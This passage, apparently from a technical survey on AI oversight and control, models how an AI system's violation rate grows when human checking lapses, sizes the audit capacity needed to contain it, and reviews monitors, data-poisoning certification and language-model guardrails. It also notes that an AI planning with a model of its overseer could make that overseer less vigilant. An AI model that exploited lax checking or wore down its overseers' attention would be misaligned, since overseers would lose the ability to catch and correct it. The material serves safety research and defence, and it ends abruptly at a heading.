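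The function V = −ln H from the earlier sections also extends to several overseers and AI systems. Averaging its overseer terms over the overseers and its AI terms over the AI systems gives a quantity that stays constant. Suppose all overseers start at 0.5, half of the AI systems at 0.05 and the other half at 0.15.

| | Value of V |
| --- | --- |
| At the start | 5.647 |
| Lowest value with the riskier half at 0.5 | 5.240 |
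| Lowest value with the average at 0.5 | 5.940 |

The average violation rate peaks at about 0.45, below 0.5, but the riskier half of the systems peak at about 0.60. An analyst who replaced the 50 systems with a single one at the average starting rate of 0.1 would have found a peak of 0.46 and certified them all.

The reduction requires equal payoffs within each group. If a caught violation lowers the payoff more for some systems than for others, their log-odds diverge. The epidemic models described earlier use a similar simplification for a very large population.

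Learners that differ may still affect only a few others. On the face of a box where one junction's setting is at its limit, only that junction's update needs checking. If each of 100 junctions responds to four neighbours, a face needs samples over four settings instead of 99. With five points per setting, that is 625 samples per face and 125,000 over all 200 faces, or about 2,000 processor-hours at the speed of the traffic experiment. The check still holds if more distant junctions have some influence, as long as their combined effect is smaller than the smallest inward speed.

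Some rules don't need samples over the face at all. If raising any other learner's setting always pushes a learner's update in the same direction, the worst point of each face is a corner that the analyst knows in advance, as in the two-player game with fourth powers. This works equally well for many players. Take 100 firms, each of which changes its output x at the rate

0.5 − 2x − 0.002 × (total output of the other firms)

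and a box in which every output lies between 0.15 and 0.3. On the face x = 0.15, the worst case is that the other 99 firms produce 0.3 each, and the rate is still 0.14. On the face x = 0.3, the worst case is that they produce 0.15 each, and the rate is −0.13. Since the firms are alike, these two evaluations prove that the 100-dimensional box is a trapping region for small enough steps.

If the unsafe set depends only on an average, it is sometimes enough to track that average. Suppose many AI systems face the same total checking rate c, and their average violation rate ȳ must stay at or below 0.5. The average changes at a rate of (1 − 4c) times the average of y(1−y). Because y(1−y) is concave, its average is at most ȳ(1−ȳ). So when ȳ is rising, it rises no faster than a single system's violation rate would from the same level. The audit formula from the section on control barrier functions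 therefore works for any number of systems, with ȳ in place of y. It doesn't prevent a few systems from violating almost every time while the average stays low.

All these shortcuts assume that the analyst knows the learning rule. In 2023, Iosif Sakos, Antonios Varvitsiotis and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way to estimate it from a few observations of a single learning path. They fit polynomials to the observed motion and use sum-of-squares optimisation to impose prior knowledge about the learners, which makes up for missing data. For example, a cubic polynomial for dy/dt in the oversight game has ten unknown coefficients. If the analyst knows that violation rates of 0 and 1 never change, the polynomial must have the form y(1−y)(a + bx + cy), and three exact observations at suitable points determine a, b and c.

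An estimated rule can support a proof only if the analyst can show that its error is smaller than the inward speed at the boundary. Observations from one path are weak evidence about distant states unless the assumed form of the rule is correct.

### Parameters that training can reach

A neural network's joint state contains every weight, so dividing up its space is impractical. For a network with a million weights, cutting a face once along each of its 999,999 dimensions gives 2^999,999 pieces. Researchers have instead borrowed interval arithmetic from the verification of trained networks. They give each weight a lower and an upper bound and carry the bounds through the computation. The compute required then grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network, but the bounds may be too wide to be useful.

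Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, use this approach to enclose every set of parameters that training could produce if someone tampered with the data. The analyst states what tampering is possible, such as changing up to n examples by a limited amount, removing n examples or replacing them. At each training step, the program

- takes the region that contains all parameters reachable so far,
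- bounds the network's outputs and then its gradients over all parameters in the region and all permitted data,
- subtracts the learning rate times these gradients to get the next region.

This is a forward reachable set for training. The program computes a region for every step, so the guarantee covers the whole path up to the last step computed. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) introduced the approach for poisoning attacks, in which someone deliberately corrupts the training data. The later framework also covers data removal and privacy.

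A model with a single parameter θ shows why the regions grow. Suppose θ learns the mean of ten labels with a learning rate of 0.1, and someone may move one label by up to 1 in either direction. The mean can then vary over an interval of width 0.2. Each step replaces θ with θ − 0.1(θ − mean), so a larger θ gets a larger downward correction, and the true range of θ never becomes wider than 0.2. Plain interval arithmetic bounds θ and the correction separately, which allows the largest θ to get the smallest correction. The width of its interval grows by 10 per cent plus 0.02 at each step and reaches about 2,756 after 100 steps.

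Sosnin and colleagues describe two tighter kinds of region. Polytopes, which are regions with flat faces, can capture dependencies between parameters but require solving a set of optimisation problems at every step. Regions defined by mixed-integer constraints are the most precise, but they lead to NP-hard problems, which have no known efficient general algorithm.

The guarantee assumes a fixed starting point, fixed hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and a fixed order of training examples. Sosnin and colleagues say that these assumptions can be relaxed, but that doing so takes more computation and loosens the guarantee. The fixed order is a serious restriction for interacting learners because their policies affect which data they receive next, so tampering at one step alters all the later data.

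### Certified regions for updates

An operator who controls the training program can restrict the parameters directly, without predicting where training would go. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) looks for a region around a trained model's parameters in which every model meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. If an update lands outside the region, the program projects it back. For a box, it resets each out-of-range weight to its nearest limit. The box is then invariant by construction, whatever data or training algorithm produced the updates.

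The method has to find a large box, since a box that contains only the current parameters is safe but allows no learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues widen the box by gradient steps, with a penalty that grows while the certified accuracy is too low. Certifying one box takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once on the same data, but the search needs many such evaluations. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early. Later growth was mostly in weights with little effect on the output, so the program saves boxes along the way.

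The experiments ran on two NVIDIA L40 graphics processors. The largest image-recognition network updated in full had only two convolutional layers of eight channels each and one dense layer, or tens of thousands of weights at most. It learned to recognise handwritten digits in five stages, two digits at a time. In the hardest setting, where the network has to tell apart all the digits seen so far, its accuracy was competitive with methods that give no guarantee. Accuracy still fell as tasks accumulated, because each new task adds a box and the parameters have to stay in all of them. Keeping 15,000 old examples improved the results considerably.

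For colour images, the researchers used ResNet18, a network with about 11 million weights. They trained all of it on the first task and then updated only its last layer, which has about 5,000 weights for ten classes. Czechowski and Oliehoek had suggested retraining only the last layer for their own method, to combine large networks with a low-dimensional joint state.

Larger networks need much narrower boxes. Take a neuron with 1,000 inputs of size 1 and weights of about 0.03 with random signs. Its output is typically about 1. If each weight may change by 0.001, or about 3 per cent, the changes can all push the output in the same direction and move it by 1. The next layer widens this range further. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that the early layers of a deep network may become effectively frozen, because changes there spread through the most layers, while the last layers remain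 free to learn.

The certificate is also statistical when the requirement concerns all possible inputs instead of a fixed test set. At 99 per cent confidence, the analyst has to subtract 4.8 percentage points from the certified accuracy with 1,000 random test examples, or 1.5 points with 10,000. This correction doesn't depend on the number of weights, but the examples must not have been used to choose the box.

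*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same regions to reinforcement learning. Its certificate allows several safe actions in a state, so the policy can switch among them as it learns a new task.

A model's parameters stay in the box however the other learners behave, because every update passes through the projection. The certified requirement, however, is an average over a fixed distribution of inputs, so the model's accuracy may be lower than the certified value if other learners adapt and send it different inputs.

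## Human overseers whose adaptation is uncertain

A training program can reset a model's weights to the edge of a permitted box, but no one can reset a human overseer this way. Most calculations for the oversight game so far have assumed that the overseer follows the replicator rule, so one formula gives the checking rate at every later time. Real overseers also adapt to the system they watch, and researchers have measured some of these changes, though rarely in a form that a proof could use.

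### What happens to people who work beside reliable systems

Colonoscopy offers unusually direct data on how doctors adapt to AI. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study counted only procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before AI came into routine use and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

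*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no significant loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 39.5 per cent with it, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards, which did not differ significantly from the start. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3 per cent before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after.

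The two results conflict less than they seem to. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds in Poland (interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). Both intervals include a fall of 11 to 24 per cent in the odds, although the studies counted different growths. The Polish doctors were also still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. An overseer is in the same position as the Polish doctors, because the AI system stays in use.

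Neither study shows how quickly performance changed, because each compares averages over whole phases. The direction of change is also uncertain. Detection rates fell for six of the Norwegian doctors, rose for five and stayed about the same for two, but with around 100 procedures per doctor in most phases, much of this variation could be chance.

Attention also depends on how often there is something to find. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic routine watched for faults and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, people caught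 far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it kept changing. The difference vanished when monitoring was their only task.

Advice can also replace people's own judgement. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and co-authors, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent in the most experienced group and from 80 to 20 per cent in the least experienced. But people can also trust a machine too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate.

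In the oversight game, these effects could change how often the overseer checks and what share of violations a check finds. None of the studies gives a rate of change for either that a designer could put into an equation, and for a particular overseer it is unclear even whether they would rise or fall.

### An audit capacity that does not depend on the overseer

One answer is to prepare for the worst overseer, who stops checking altogether. As shown in earlier sections, a team that can audit a quarter of all cases is enough even then, while a team capped at 20 per cent eventually fails. The smaller team does delay the failure, because under its audits the log-odds of a violation rise at a rate of only 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The log-odds are −ln 9 at y = 0.1 and zero at the limit y = 0.5, so the violation rate reaches the limit after ln 9/0.2, or about 11 units of learning time. A lower starting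 rate only delays this further, to about 23 units from y = 0.01.

The capacity that is always enough depends on the AI system's payoffs. To get the general rule, let G be what the AI system gains from an unchecked violation and P what it loses from a checked one. With total checking c, a violation pays G(1−c) − Pc and compliance pays nothing, so the log-odds of a violation change at the rate

G − (G + P)c

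This is zero or negative when c is at least G/(G + P), so a team with that capacity is always enough. With G = 1 and P = 3, that capacity is 25 per cent. If the gain G may be 2 instead of 1, the team needs 40 per cent.

| Audit cap | Time until y rises from 0.1 to 0.5, gain 1 | The same, gain 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No team | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| 25% | never | 2.9 |
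| 40% | never | never |

All times assume that the overseer never checks and the team audits at its cap. Below the required capacity, the guarantee still holds for the limited time in the table, which an operator can use to pause the AI system or find more auditors.

The rule holds for the replicator equation and for any other continuous learning rule under which the violation rate doesn't rise while violating has a lower payoff than complying. Under this rule, raising the penalty from 3 to 9 also cuts the required capacity from 25 to 10 per cent. With a predictable overseer and no team, the same increase made the peaks in y higher, because the overseer relaxed for longer.

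If a check finds only a share q of the violations it covers, the capacity the team needs rises to G/(q(G + P)). If auditors detect violations at the rate Wolfe's volunteers detected targets that appeared once in a hundred cases, q is 0.7 and the team needs a capacity of 36 per cent. However, the team needs its full capacity only when y is close to 0.5, and by then about half of the audited cases contain a violation. If the auditors' attention recovers at once, q is 0.93 and 27 per cent is enough. If it lags behind the violation rate, the requirement is between 27 and 36 per cent.

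### Any behaviour, or a bounded set

The human response bound is the set of human behaviours that a guarantee covers. *Human-AI Safety* argues for the widest bound, on the grounds that an AI system is always uncertain about a person's internal state and should therefore be able to maintain safety under any conceivable behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases. The audit rule meets that standard for the overseer, but it requires a team large enough to replace the overseer, most of whose members are idle most of the time.

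Engineers usually accept a narrower bound by stating an operational design domain, the conditions and behaviours under which a system should operate safely. For aircraft collision avoidance, it includes physical limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Nothing physical stops overseers from checking less, so a bound on their behaviour has to come from a rule or from data.

A rule could set a floor on x, for example by having the software release no further work until the overseer has checked at least 10 per cent of cases. The team would then need a capacity of only (0.25 − 0.1)/0.9, or 16.7 per cent. With a floor of 5 per cent, it would need 21 per cent. However, the software can enforce clicks but not attention, so a floor on x has no effect on q.

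A limit on how fast the overseer relaxes only delays violations of the cap, and only a floor on the checking rate, or enough auditors, makes the guarantee permanent. For example, an overseer might start by checking 50 per cent of the time and let the odds of a check fall by a factor of e per unit of time, the fastest fall the replicator rule permits. With a cap of 20 per cent and a start at y = 0.1, the violation rate then reaches the cap after about 22 units instead of 11.

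A designer who estimates the bound from data usually gets probabilities for the person's actions. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) turns these into a set by allowing every action whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold and treating all allowed actions alike. Errors in the probabilities then do no harm as long as the set still contains what the person does. Raising the threshold makes the robot less cautious but excludes more of what people occasionally do.

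### Sets that widen when predictions fail

A fixed set of human controls to guard against is too wide for most people and too narrow for a few. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) lets the set depend on how well a model has predicted the person so far. In the paper, a robot car merges near a human-driven car. In the model, the driver picks a trajectory with probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the driver's reward and β measures how closely the driver follows the model. When β is close to zero, all trajectories are about equally likely. The robot estimates β from the last two seconds of driving and guards against every control that appears in a sufficiently likely trajectory. If the driver behaves unexpectedly, the estimate of β drops and the set grows until it includes nearly every control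 available to the driver.

They compared this with a monitor that always guards against every possible control, over 20 simulated interactions for each type of driver. At a roundabout, with drivers who fitted the model, the rate at which the safety controller overrode the planner fell from 23.3 to 4.7, and the robot's reward rose by about 28 per cent. With distracted drivers, whom the model did not describe, the override rate was almost the same (41.7 against 42.1). Neither monitor allowed a collision. A version that relied on the game model without β collided with distracted drivers in 25 per cent of runs.

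Zero collisions in 20 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 per cent. The guarantee can also fail at the moment of switching, because a state can be safe against the narrow set but already unsafe against the wide one. It therefore depends on the robot detecting the need to switch in time.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, use reachability to calculate how long a robot could take to learn about a person. They treat the robot's current estimate as the state and the person's behaviour as the control that changes it. The best-case learning time is the shortest time in which any behaviour could bring the estimate to a chosen confidence. The worst-case time assumes the person delays the robot's learning as long as the model permits.

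In one example, a robot in a bookshop uses a model that predicts a pedestrian will walk to the door, and it starts with even odds that the model is wrong. It observes the pedestrian about every 0.45 seconds and has to become 90 per cent sure that the model is wrong. Even in the best case this takes between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the pedestrian starts. The robot can find out quickly if the pedestrian walks away from the door in open space near it, but in a cramped corner every move that avoids the shelves is consistent with the model being right or wrong. The delay is longer if the robot starts out more confident in its model.

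Their driving example uses the worst-case time. An autonomous car turns left while an oncoming driver may either go straight or turn, and at some point the car stops guarding against both. The table shows averages for a car that starts out believing the two equally likely, except in the first row, where the starting belief doesn't matter. A negative gap means a collision.

| When the car commits to one prediction | Distance still to go at the end | Smallest gap between the cars |
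| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After a fixed 0.33 s | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After the worst-case time to learn | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

Waiting for the calculated time recovered about half of the distance lost to caution but reduced the gap by 18 centimetres. The bound on human responses is narrow here, because the driver may take only actions with a probability of at least 27 per cent under the true intention. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the times only for models with very few unknowns, such as a choice between two destinations.

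A long run of unchecked cases can likewise show that an overseer has stopped checking. For an overseer who normally checks a quarter of the cases, 17 unchecked cases in a row are enough to raise an alarm, because the chance of skipping that many while still checking at the usual rate is below 1 per cent. For an overseer who normally checks 5 per cent, it takes 90. The alarm is slowest for the overseers who check least, and their cases also have the least room for error. But if the AI system learns with a step of 0.01 per case, the 11 time units under a 20 per cent cap correspond to about 1,100 cases, and after 90 of them y has risen on average only from 0.1 to about 0.12. A team of 20 per cent with a reserve that can bring it to 25 per cent therefore gives nearly the same protection as a permanent team of 25 per cent. The weaknesses of this arrangement are false alarms, which will happen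 eventually, and overseers whose checking declines slowly enough to look normal.

### Games that include what the machine may learn later

An opponent who knows how the machine forms its beliefs can exploit them by looking harmless for as long as that helps. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in the safety calculation. An autonomous car approaches someone on the road who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. Each type has its own range of speeds, and the car updates its belief about the type as it watches. The game's state includes both the physical positions and the car's belief. The opponent tries to cause a collision and may mislead the car to do so.

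The game limits the opponent by assuming that the person's next action fits at least one type to which the car currently gives a probability of at least ε. If ε is zero, the car guards against both types at all times. If ε is positive, the car may temporarily ignore an unlikely type, but it plans for the possibility that this type will become likely again. If the assumption holds and the game has an exact solution, a car that starts in the computed safe set provably reaches its target without a collision.

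Hu and colleagues could solve the game on a grid for a simplified crossing. They set ε to 0.2 and ran 1,000 trials per policy. They then repeated the trials with a person who also acted like types whose probability had fallen as low as 0.05.

| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Mean time to finish | Failures, assumption broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the likeliest type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
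| Ignore types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Always guard against both types | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

The policy takes about a quarter less time than full caution when its assumption holds, but it is hardly safer than a policy with no guarantee when the assumption fails.

A version with 18 dimensions was too large for a grid, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning. The failure rate rose from 5.7 per cent against a person who fit the assumption to 36.4 per cent against one who broke it. The cautious policy wasn't safe either. It failed in 22.3 and 8.1 per cent of trials in the same two cases, and in most trials it didn't finish within the time limit. Hu and colleagues state that they can offer no theoretical guarantee once the solution is learned. With people who weren't hostile, their policy failed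 in 0.5 per cent of trials, compared with 10.3 per cent for the policy that relies on the most likely type.

The car also learned to probe for a person's type. In one trial, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements to hide their type. The car deliberately turned left, which prompted a movement that revealed the type, and then passed safely in front. An audit team could similarly plant a violation among an overseer's cases to see whether the overseer finds it.

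### Learned models of how people learn

All the sets so far describe what a person might do next. A designer could instead try to predict how the person's understanding will change. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to do this for people who steer a robot arm by hand gestures. The arm drifted in one direction, and users had to learn to compensate. The method assumes that people choose nearly optimal actions given their current, possibly mistaken, picture of the robot. It also approximates the robot's motion as linear and the person's goal as quadratic to make training manageable.

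Twelve people supplied the training data, and ten others took part in the test. In one condition, the robot blended its commands equally with the user's to teach them. At first it exaggerated the drift, so the early movements strayed further from the right path. Over the whole session, users with the teaching robot acted significantly closer to the optimum than users who learned alone, but they did not notice any improvement.

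This is the least cautious approach, because the model predicts a single course of learning for an average learner, with no set of other possible courses around it. All participants were aged 18 to 34 and had technical backgrounds, and each condition consisted of three attempts of about a minute. The paper warns that the model may fail for people unlike those in the training data. If users have a bias that the method doesn't allow for, the network will fit it with the wrong parameters, and the robot may then influence people in unintended ways.

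In one of the simulations, the robot's reward had no term for changing the user's goal. But its planner contained a model of how users change their minds, and it spent extra effort early on to move the user towards the robot's own goal, because that saved effort later. An AI system that plans with an accurate model of its overseer could similarly make the overseer less vigilant because that makes its task easier. Predicting with an accurate model of the human is safer only if the system isn't rewarded, even indirectly, for the wrong changes in the human.

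### When the filter changes the overseer

The oversight game shows how a safety filter may itself cause the overseer to relax. So far the overseer has lost 5 for every violation it failed to check, whether or not the team caught it. Suppose instead that the overseer loses nothing when the team catches the violation. If the team always audits a share a of the unchecked cases, the overseer expects to lose 5y(1 − a) by not checking, so checking is better only when y is above 1/(5(1 − a)).

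With a = 0.2, the standing team raises that threshold, and with it the equilibrium violation rate, from 0.2 to 0.25. Total checking at equilibrium stays at 25 per cent, the rate at which the AI system is indifferent, but the overseer's own checking rate falls by three quarters, to 6.25 per cent. The overseer also recovers more slowly. At y = 0.4 the odds of a check grow at a rate of 0.6 instead of 1, so some states that the capped-audit calculation classed as safe with a predictable overseer are no longer safe.

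This objection does not affect the capacity rule, which assumes nothing about the overseer. It does undermine guarantees that rely on the overseer, unless the designer changes the overseer's incentives or measures the response. An employer can hold overseers responsible for violations that the team had to catch, which restores the original threshold of 0.2. The team can also wait to intervene until y is close to the limit, as a barrier filter with a large α does, so that overseers usually bear the consequences of their own checking. Any data used to bound the response should come from overseers who know that the filter exists, since data from before the filter describe a different situation.

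Loss of attention needs a different remedy, because a filter that works well makes violations rare. Airport screening systems insert artificial images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to keep screeners practised. If 1 per cent of cases contain a violation, planting one more for every ten real cases raises the share to 10 per cent. In Wolfe's experiment, participants missed 30 per cent of targets at the lower share and 16 per cent at the higher. Planting violations adds a tenth to the auditors' work, and it may not help if they learn to recognise the planted ones.

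### What statistical calibration can promise

A designer who can't find a bound that always holds can look for one that holds with a stated probability, usually by conformal prediction. Suppose a company has recorded the lowest checking rate that each of 99 overseers reached over a whole run with an AI system. If the next overseer comes from the same population, their lowest rate is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so the chance that it is below the fifth-lowest recorded rate is at most 5 per cent. If that fifth-lowest rate is 10 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that a team with a capacity of 16.7 per cent is enough for a new overseer.

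This method needs no theory of how people learn. Each record covers a whole run, so the 5 per cent chance of falling below the bound is also for a whole run and doesn't add up from moment to moment. It applies only to runs as long as those on record. Among 100 new overseers, about five will fall below the bound.

The 5 per cent bound assumes that the new overseers come from the same population as the 99, which may not hold. If a new version of the AI system makes fewer mistakes, overseers may relax more than the 99 did. If the probability of every event differs by at most d between the old and new distributions of lowest rates, the chance of a miss is at most 5 per cent plus d. But nobody knows d until the new overseers have worked with the new system.

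In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that needs no such assumption. It makes a new prediction every period and adjusts the error level used to build the predicted set. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 4.75 percentage points, which widens the set, and each correct prediction raises it by 0.25 points, which narrows the set. One miss therefore offsets 19 correct predictions. Whatever people do, the share of misses over the first 1,000 periods is between 3 and 7 per cent.

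But this guarantee applies only to the average. Suppose overseers check a little more every week for 200 weeks. Every prediction of a minimum rate is then correct, the level climbs from 5 to 55 per cent, and the predicted set becomes narrow. If the overseers then suddenly relax, the method can miss 12 weeks in a row before the level falls below zero. Once it does, the predicted set contains every possible behaviour, including no checks at all, and the team can cover that only if it can reach the full G/(G + P).

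## Path guarantees for AI systems in use and in training

Two numbers describe the whole joint state in the oversight game. The state of a conversation between a person and an AI system can't be described so briefly, because the outcome depends on what the person believes, what the system has understood and what is happening around them. *Human-AI Safety*, by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, still treats such a conversation as a dynamical system and applies safety values and filters to it.

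### A person, an AI system and the world

The state has three parts: the state of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal state z. For a chatbot, z can be the list of numbers that a language model computes from the conversation so far. At each turn the person and the chatbot act, and all three parts change. The chatbot has direct access only to z, so the calculation is done on z.

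Safety means that the person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are met at all times. The system treats these needs as constraints and includes preferences in its objective. Since a chatbot often can't observe an injury, the calculation uses an inferred failure set: all internal states in which the system infers that a failure may have happened.

Suppose a child asks a chatbot how to heat food. Advice to put the food in a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may choose a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. A chatbot that accounts for later steps tells the child at the start to use a microwave-safe bowl.

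The maximal safe set is the discriminating kernel from the section on viability, with the person as an adversary who has to stay within the human response bound. If h is the safety margin, the safety value satisfies

V(z) = max over the system's actions of min over the person's actions of min{ h(z), average of V(next z) }

The average is over what the system may observe next.

The filter combines a fallback policy that tries only to avoid failure, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a proposed action, and an intervention rule. The rule allows the action if the monitor predicts that the fallback would still work, and otherwise replaces it, for example with the fallback's action. The theorem in *Human-AI Safety* states that if the fallback works from the starting state, the system never enters the inferred failure set, for any task policy and any human behaviour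 within the bound. The proof assumes that the monitor is accurate, so the fallback still works after any approved action. It also still works after a fallback action, because it worked one step earlier.

The argument doesn't require the task policy to stay the same, so the guarantee also covers a model that keeps learning behind the filter. But in the paper's design, the monitor takes the base model's internal state as input. Further training of the whole model changes what that state represents, which may make the monitor inaccurate. A filter for a learning system therefore needs an encoder that training doesn't change.

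### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem concerns the inferred failure set, not failures in the world. It extends to real failures only if the true situation is always among those the system considers possible, and the failure set includes every internal state in which any of these possible situations is a failure. These conditions are very strict. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 read a chat in which an assistant had helped a child make popcorn. The child had only said thanks, but GPT-4 listed several ways the child might have been hurt, such as a cracked bowl or burns from steam. Under the strict conditions, this chat already counts as a failure, and a chatbot could hardly give any cooking advice. If the designer relaxes them, the theorem no longer excludes harms that the system rates as unlikely or cannot represent.

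The bound on human responses also depends on z. For example, a designer may assume that people who know the consequences of a harmful act won't do it. If the system wrongly infers that the child knows metal is dangerous in a microwave, the bound doesn't include the child microwaving the metal bowl, and the theorem doesn't cover the accident.

The formula for V also takes an average, which conflicts with the definition of the safe set, which requires that no path ever enters the failure set. Suppose the chatbot considers telling the child to switch on a microwave with a bowl inside, and will learn only afterwards what the bowl is made of. With probability 0.9 the bowl is ceramic and V is 1. With probability 0.1 it is metal and V is −5. The average is 0.4, so a monitor based on this formula approves the advice, although the advice leads to failure one time in ten.

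Using the worst observation instead of the average would restore the definition but make the system much more cautious. Alternatively, the designer can set h to 1 at safe states and 0 at failures. V is then the probability of staying safe forever against the worst permitted human, and the advice gets a value of 0.9. The designer can require a value of at least 0.999, but the risks still add up if the monitor applies this limit to each action separately.

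Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances to be possible for learned systems for the foreseeable future. They warn that even high-confidence assurances do not rule out extremely rare events with severe consequences.

### A guardrail that learns from consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind in *From Refusal to Recovery* and tested it in simulations. Most guardrails for language models block proposed outputs that they classify as unacceptable. Blocking isn't always safe, since a car that gets no steering command keeps going.

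Their guardrail is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, and normally a higher score means a more likely token. Pandya and colleagues retrained the model so that the score is the safety value of choosing that token. The sign of the score then serves as the monitor, and the token with the highest score is the fallback action. The training target is

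Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)h(s′) + γ min{ h(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state of the simulator, z′ is the guardrail's encoding of the new text description, and γ is 0.99. The margin h is measured in the simulation, for example as the distance to the nearest obstacle, not judged from the text. During training the guardrail may choose only among tokens to which the original model gives high probability, because otherwise it tends to produce gibberish. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card.

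As in Li and Azizan's method, the discount factor γ can hide distant failures. If γ is 0.99 and the margin stays at 2 for 30 steps, then inevitably falls to −0.5, the formula gives 2 − 2.5 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.15, so the state counts as safe.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed past two obstacles while the guardrail reads a text description and chooses left, straight or right. The table compares the guardrail with other controllers on the same task.

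| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Guardrail reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, not trained on the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The guardrail performs nearly as well as the controller with full information. Some of that controller's failures may come from starting points where no steering could have avoided a crash.

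The monitor is much weaker than the driving results suggest. It approves 99 per cent of the actions from which the fallback can recover, but flags only 56 per cent of those from which the fallback can't. It lets the other 44 per cent through, so the theorem's requirement of an accurate monitor isn't met. Pandya and colleagues attribute the misses to the guardrail overestimating its ability to recover.

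Pandya and colleagues also tested whether the monitor needs to look ahead. They trained one to predict only whether the next step would cause a failure, and paired it with a recovery policy that had performed almost as well as the full-access controller when it steered all the time. The pair did hardly better than having no recovery policy, because the alarm came when the car could no longer avoid the obstacle. The monitor had treated states outside the viability kernel as safe because the failure was more than one step away. The full guardrail, trained only once, had the highest success rate with each of three driving models of increasing size.

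In a shopping test, the agent had to remove up to five items from a cart to bring the total under 50 dollars. The guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the model it was derived from succeeded from five. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven without special training, so the test gives little evidence about the method's value.

### Advice to a driver who never learns

The last test is the closest to human oversight. The guardrail gives written advice to a driver simulated by another language model, but only when the driver's intended action looks dangerous. The driver failed in 54.7 per cent of runs without advice and in 25.4 per cent with it. A more stubborn driver, who acts on advice only if it sounds urgent, failed in 67.8 per cent of runs without advice and in 57.1 per cent with it.

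In this test the guardrail received the correct steering action in its input, so the numbers measure how well it persuades the driver, not whether it finds the right action. With the stubborn driver, it learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capital letters. It also intervened at 72 per cent of all steps.

The simulated driver is a fixed model that reacts to the fiftieth warning the same way as to the first. A real driver who gets a warning at most steps will probably start to ignore them, as the research on attention in the previous section suggests. The guardrail's success with capital letters would then decline with use, and training against a fixed driver gives no information about how fast. To cover such a driver, the state would have to include how closely the driver still follows the warnings, and the response bound would have to limit how quickly this can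 decline.

Pandya and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee. They note that others have derived statistical guarantees for learned controllers after training, for instance with conformal prediction. Their method also needs a simulator that reports failures reliably, which few fields outside driving have.

### Steering a model while it writes

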